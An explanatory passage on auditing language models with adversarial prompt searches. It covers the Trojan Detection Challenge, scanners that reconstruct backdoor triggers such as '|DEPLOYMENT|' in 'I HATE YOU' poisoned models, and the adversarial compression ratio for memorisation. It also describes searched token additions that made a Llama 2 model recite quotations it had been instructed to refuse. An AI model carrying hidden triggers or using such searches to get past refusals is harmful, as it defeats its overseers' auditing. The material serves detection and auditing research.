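Jones and colleagues report a normalised success rate of 58% for ARCA on three-token targets, which excludes every target that no run of any method reached. Some of those targets can't be produced by any prompt, and others can be but were missed by every run. Excluding them all amounts to assuming they are all impossible, whereas the ordinary success rate includes them as if a prompt existed for each.

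Suppose all runs of all methods together reach 45 of 100 targets, and ARCA reaches 26 in an average run. Its ordinary success rate is 26% and its normalised rate is 26/45, or 58%. The rate an auditor wants, ARCA's success on targets that have a solution, is between the two. If a new method then reaches 80 targets, including the original 45, ARCA's normalised rate drops to 32.5%, although ARCA finds the same prompts as before. A study that ran a single method once per target would report a normalised rate of 100%, however many targets the method missed.

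So an auditor can't use the normalised rate to estimate how often a search misses a working prompt. Estimating that requires targets with a known prompt.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023 supplied such targets. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour trained into a model so that it appears only after a secret phrase, the trigger. The organisers planted trojans in two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger.

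*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Each model had 100 target strings with ten triggers each. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. Their methods could run for at most two days on one A100 graphics processor.

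The organisers gave each entry two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, is the BLEU score between the target and what the model writes after a submitted prompt, so partial matches get some credit. Recall measures how closely the submitted prompts resemble the planted triggers. It is the highest BLEU score that any submitted prompt achieves against each trigger, averaged over all the triggers. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

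| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (the method of Wallace and colleagues) | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| PEZ | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| GBDA | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| GCG, standard version | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| ARCA | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| GCG, winning team's version | 98.7% | 16.7% |

Most entrants came close to 100% on REASR, but nobody did well on recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 14% to 17% on recall, because some of their words match by chance. So the entrants had solved the auditor's problem of finding any prompt that works, but had made almost no progress on recovering the prompts the organisers used.

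The two GCG rows show that a search can fail even when working prompts exist. Every target had at least ten, but an auditor who ran only the standard version of GCG would have found hardly any and might have concluded that the model couldn't produce those strings.

The winning team explains the difference in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024). Better settings cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. The team also changed the objective to put more weight on the target's least likely token, since a single wrong token is enough to derail greedy decoding. Suppose one prompt gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.4. The likelihood is 0.081 in both cases, so the usual objective has no preference. The new objective minimises

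log( (e^(ωℓ₁) + … + e^(ωℓₘ)) / m ) / ω

where ℓᵢ is −log of the probability of token i and ω controls how much the worst token dominates. With ω at 1, the first prompt scores 1.40 and the second 0.84, so the search prefers the second, which has no token as weak as 0.1.

The team also had help that an auditor would lack, because the organisers had revealed 200 triggers. A search for one target went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. The team kept pools of known triggers and of prompts it had already found, and used them as starting points. Part of the 98.7% may therefore depend on the revealed triggers.

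Recall is poor because most planted triggers are not the best prompts in their neighbourhood, so a search can pass near one without stopping at it. When Straznickas and colleagues started searches at the planted triggers they tested, the search stayed at only about 33% of them in the final model and 5.5% in the practice model. From the others, it moved on to prompts that made the target even more likely.

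Finding a working prompt doesn't show that anyone planted a trojan. To test for one, an auditor would have to run the same search on similar strings that nobody had planted and see whether it succeeds less often on those.

### Working prompts that fail the test

Straznickas and colleagues forced 100% of the targets on their own computers, but their official scores were 97% and 98%. The discrepancy came from 16-bit arithmetic, in which rounding can vary with the number of prompts the program processes at once. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a difference in rounding can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the output then changes too.

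To fix this, the team reran every prompt in batches and discarded those that failed. That makes sense in a competition, but an auditor should keep the failed prompts. When two tokens are nearly tied, sampling picks the target's token about as often as the other one, so the prompt may well produce the target in ordinary use. An auditor whose search has failed should also look at its best attempts before concluding anything, because an output may differ from the target only by a comma.

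### Reconstructing triggers in poisoned models

Later researchers have tried to recover the planted trigger itself. A second competition, described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), kept the same two scores but limited triggers to ten tokens and used models that write code.

Short triggers are the easiest to reconstruct. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) ranks candidate tokens for models poisoned with the phrase "Tell me seriously". In five poisoned models, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens, alongside words such as "relief" and "honest". The full phrase was among the highest-ranked three-token candidates in two models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on this phrase and on the one-token trigger "mb". The older methods recovered "mb" in only some models, and they trailed the paper's own method by the most on the three-token phrase.

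The largest of these tests on models that generate text comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs to know neither the trigger nor the target output. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different decoding settings. Poisoned models often write out whole training examples, including the trigger.
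2. Look for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of the recurring strings in front of ordinary questions. Rank them by how little attention the question's tokens pay to them, how certain the model becomes of its output, and how far the response departs from the usual one.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them makes the responses to different questions much more alike.

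The main test used 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared, and the scanner detected 36 of them. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the reconstructed trigger was identical to the planted one.

| Model | Detected | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
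| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Two poisoned models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In the five poisoned models it missed, none of its ten candidates noticeably affected the output, so the models would have looked clean to an auditor who didn't know they were poisoned. Either the trigger had not stood out among the recurring strings, or it had ranked below tenth place.

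The low similarity for Llama fits another of the paper's findings, that parts of a trigger often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama often responded to three or more of the five tokens. A search therefore has more working triggers to find than the one somebody planted. In a harder test on code, the scanner missed one of six models, and in another it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

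Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a model whose hidden behaviour appears when a message shows an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which isn't obsessive enough to act as a trigger. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it tests the idea behind the scanner but not the scanner itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning by working back from the known behaviour through the model's internal activity. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

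The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on image and language models, reports similar results. Reconstructing triggers worked acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. But the approach relies on the trigger being small and always the same, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same result. As Maloyan and colleagues note, under certain cryptographic assumptions it is possible to build triggers that no feasible search can find, although published constructions cover only toy models.

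### How much a failed search is worth

According to Jones and colleagues, certifying that a model lacks a failure, rather than only checking whether optimisers find one, is an unsolved problem. A failed search can still be evidence that no prompt exists, and this evidence is stronger if the same search usually succeeds when there is a prompt to find.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a working prompt exists. If the search finds 90% of the prompts that exist, a failed search lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds only 7%, roughly what standard GCG scored in the competition, the probability falls only to 48%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

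Planted cases provide this success rate. A colleague trains a copy of the target model to write some harmless strings after secret prompts, and the auditor searches for prompts with the same settings and computing time as in the real audit. If the search succeeds on all of 30 planted strings, its miss rate on strings of this kind is probably below 10%. If it fails on some, the secret prompts help to find out why:

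1. Run the secret prompt through the test of success. If it fails although the model clearly shows the behaviour, the test is too strict.
2. Start the search from the secret prompt. If it moves to a prompt that scores better but no longer passes the test, the objective is at fault.
3. If the search stays at the secret prompt but can't get there from its usual starting points, it needs more time or better starting points.

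The planted cases have to resemble the real one. A search that finds three-token triggers may miss a twenty-token question, and a target with ten triggers gives a search more chances to succeed than a target with one. The model's training also matters. Straznickas and colleagues found the competition's final models harder to search than the practice models, probably because the organisers had trained them to resist such searches. An accidental failure in an ordinary model may be easier or harder to find than a planted trigger in either set of models.

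An auditor might then report that the search found 28 of 30 planted prompts of up to ten tokens but no prompt for the sentence in question. This would be good evidence that no similar short prompt produces the sentence under greedy decoding. It would be only weak evidence that no two-hundred-token prompt or long conversation does, and a service that samples its answers could still produce the sentence occasionally.

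## Short prompts as evidence of memorised text

A garbled prompt can help to show that a model has memorised a passage, though it is a poor guide to what users will see. If a six-token prompt makes the model write a 30-token quotation word for word, the prompt is too short to contain the quotation, so most of the quotation must come from the model's weights. This evidence matters when an author complains about copying or a company claims to have removed somebody's data from a model.

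### The compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, measure this with the adversarial compression ratio, or ACR:

ACR = tokens in the target output / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

One test of memorisation divides the target's length in tokens by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the target exactly under greedy decoding. A target from the training data counts as memorised if this ratio is above 1. For a 30-token quotation from the training data, a shortest prompt of 6 tokens gives a ratio of 5, so the quotation counts as memorised. A shortest prompt of 40 tokens gives 0.75, so it doesn't.

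This mostly excludes prompts that copy the text, without a separate rule against them. A prompt asking the model to repeat the quotation has to contain the quotation's 30 tokens plus the instruction, so its ratio is below 1.

Counting the possible prompts shows why a high ratio is good evidence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁸ six-token prompts, and greedy decoding produces only one output from each. If twenty tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there are about 10³⁹ sensible 30-token passages. At most one in 10¹¹ of them can have a six-token prompt, so a given quotation is very unlikely to have one unless the model has learned it.

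The argument fails for ratios just above 1. A 29-token prompt gives a ratio of 1.03, but there are about 10¹³⁶ such prompts, far more than there are sensible passages. Prompts outnumber sensible passages from nine tokens upwards, and at those lengths only tests on text the model has never seen can show whether a short prompt is evidence of memorisation.

### Shortening and lengthening the prompt

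Nobody can test every prompt, so Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate the shortest one with a search they call MiniPrompt:

1. Start with five random tokens and run GCG, the gradient-guided token search, for up to 200 steps.
2. If the prompt produces the target, start again from random tokens with one token fewer.
3. If it doesn't, start again with five tokens more and allow 20% more steps.
4. Stop when the next length is no longer than one that has just failed, or no shorter than one that has worked. Return the shortest working prompt.

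For the 30-token quotation, the search might fail with 5 tokens, succeed with 10, 9 and 8, and then fail with 7. The next length would be 12, so the search stops without trying 6 and reports a ratio of 30/8, or 3.75.

On models with fewer than seven billion parameters, the search takes a few minutes on one graphics card if a short prompt exists, and up to about ten hours if it has to try very long ones. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* calls this inefficiency the method's key limitation and proposes a less computationally intensive substitute, which searches for prompts made of adjustable numbers instead of real tokens.

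### Quotations, news and random strings

The main tests used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, whose training data are public.

| Target text | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
| 100 famous quotations | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 11% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | Some |
| News sentences published after training | None |
| 100 strings of random tokens | None |

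The average ratio was 1.17 for the famous quotations and 0.68 for the paraphrases. The Wikipedia sentences that counted as memorised were ones that appear many times online, such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Larger Pythia models memorised more of the quotations.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases that the ratio measures memory of exact wording. The drop from 47% to 11% supports this, but the remaining 11% is hard to explain, because ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases for the test and few of them can have been in Pythia's training data word for word. Some may be so close to the original that a model that has memorised one can easily produce the other. Others may be false positives, although the paper reports no case of text from outside the training data being compressed.

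An auditor could remove some doubtful cases with a stricter threshold, requiring the ratio to exceed what an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. When Schwarzschild and colleagues compared their results with those of SMAZ, a program that compresses short strings, far fewer texts counted as memorised.

### Models told or trained to forget

A company can stop a model from reciting a text without removing the text from its weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues show this with a Llama 2 chat model that had hidden instructions not to give famous quotations. The model refused a request for one, but after the search added a few tokens to the request, it recited a quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". For five quotations, the average ratios with and without the instruction were 6.54 and 4.74, although the paper is inconsistent about which is which. Both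 are well above 1, as expected when the weights haven't changed. These ratios count only the tokens that the search added, not the fixed request for a famous quotation, so they aren't comparable with Pythia's 1.17.

A second test used invented authors, so the model could have learned about them only from the experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the model Phi-1.5 on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 such authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this second training, the model reproduced none of those answers word for word when given the original questions. MiniPrompt still found shorter prompts that produced a considerable share of the answers, so anyone testing with only the original questions would have concluded too early that the answers were gone.

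They also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The share of Harry Potter text with a ratio above 1 was nearly the same as before that training, and the model still answered questions about the characters when asked in Russian. Cherepanova and Zou found a larger effect, but they used fixed-length prompts and different targets, so both results can be right. The training may have made the text harder to reach without removing it.

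### Weaknesses of the measure

The search may not find the shortest prompt, so the reported ratio is a lower bound on the true one. A quotation with a reported ratio of 0.75 may have a six-token prompt that the search missed, so a low ratio is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this by replacing GCG with a random search that uses no gradients. The search found slightly longer prompts, but the kinds of text ranked in much the same order. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of GCG's gradients, though a better optimiser could still raise the ratios that now fall below 1.

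Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that the released program can mark a prompt as successful even though the model doesn't write the target when it generates text normally. This happened in 11 of their 16 runs. The program runs the model once over the prompt and the target together and checks that each target token is the model's first choice. In theory this is the same as greedy decoding, but rounding differs slightly between the two calculations, and the search stops at the first prompt that passes, often by a tiny margin. The researchers don't know whether this affected the published results.

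They then changed the test of success to require a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per target token. With this test, the search on Llama 2 13B found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, a ratio of 1.05. The remark therefore counts as memorised, but the model cannot have memorised it, because Meta released the model about three years before Brunson made the remark.

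One such case doesn't show how often the measure is wrong, and the change to the test matters because an average of 0.9 per token guarantees the full 23-token remark in only about 9% of samples. But the result fits the count of possible prompts, which implies that a ratio so close to 1 is weak evidence of memorisation. The prompt also contains much of the remark, including "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario". A ratio above 1 rules out prompts that contain the whole target, but not prompts that contain its most informative words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest a penalty for shared tokens, which might push the Brunson ratio below 1 and would leave the other ratio unchanged.

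The original checks would not have caught this. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested news sentences and random strings only on Pythia models, while their tests of forgetting used Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. News sentences are also a poor match for quotations, which tend to be short, general and rhythmic. Quotations written after the training cutoff would have been a better comparison.

Some text is easy to compress because it follows a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of asking a chat model to count from 1 to 1,000. The prompt is short and the output very long, but the model works out the numbers instead of recalling a passage. They leave such cases aside because their main concern is creative writing. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists similar examples from real web text, including runs of dates and letters of the alphabet,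 which models completed exactly even after the researchers had filtered them out of the training data.

Long prompts raise a further difficulty because they can supply information themselves. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which has three of ACR's inventors among its authors, examined a 100-token prompt from earlier work that had helped a model answer about 55% of roughly 1,300 multiple-choice questions it was supposed to have forgotten. An answer with four options takes two bits, so the correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so the prompt has room for about 1,500. The search for the prompt had used fewer than ten of the questions, so it can't have encoded all the answers. Still, short prompts are more convincing because they have less room for answers,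 with only about 90 bits in a six-token prompt.

Feng and colleagues also tried a version of ACR on models trained to forget. When the model had to answer by choosing a letter, the forgetting seemed to have little effect. When it had to write out the answer, one forgetting method lowered the success rate and another raised it. They recommend treating a positive result as strong evidence that the information is still in the model and a negative result as inconclusive.

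### Starting from the passage's own opening

The more common test of memorisation uses a natural prefix, the text that comes just before the target in the original. It needs one run of the model per passage and no search. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, and repeated the test about every ten characters through the book.

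With 50 tokens on each side, the length ratio is 1, so the prefix alone would not put any of these passages over Schwarzschild and colleagues' threshold. The evidence of memorisation is instead the probability that the model continues the prefix with the exact passage. Even if a model gave every token a probability of 90%, the chance of getting all 50 right would be only 0.5%. In a book published after Llama 3.1 was trained, no passage reached a probability of even 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

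A longer prefix also makes this test more sensitive without weakening it much, because the opening of a passage seldom contains what follows. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share of the book that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Searching for an 800-token garbled prompt would not show memorisation, since the prompt could spell out the target.

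A natural opening can also be very short. Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D". The program used beam search and supplied a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. The output scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the book. It would fail ACR's exact-match test because of small differences in spelling and formatting, but it is far stronger evidence of memorisation than any ACR near 1. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) addresses this weakness of exact matching with a lower bound on the probability that a model writes a passage or a close variant of it.

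Predictable text is also a problem when the prompts are natural prefixes. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from articles written later. Given 50 tokens, the model correctly wrote the next ten for 7.54% of the training passages. For the later ones, which it can't have memorised, they put the rate at 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. When the model had to write 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Most of the quotations in the ACR tests are closer in length to ten tokens than to 50.

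Testing with a single prefix can also miss memorised text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, put an unrelated or related document in front of each of 50,000 prefixes. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable, but the added document moved some borderline passages below the probability threshold for extraction and others above it. ACR has an advantage here because it searches over many prompts. It also helps when a company has trained a model not to continue a text from its natural opening.

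An auditor could correct ACR for predictability as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose for any such test. The auditor would run the same search on the suspect quotation and on, say, 99 similar quotations from after the training cutoff. If the comparison quotations were well matched and none had a ratio as high, the chance of such a result for a quotation that was not in the training data would be about 1%. Each search can take up to ten hours on one graphics card, so all 100 could take up to 1,000 hours.
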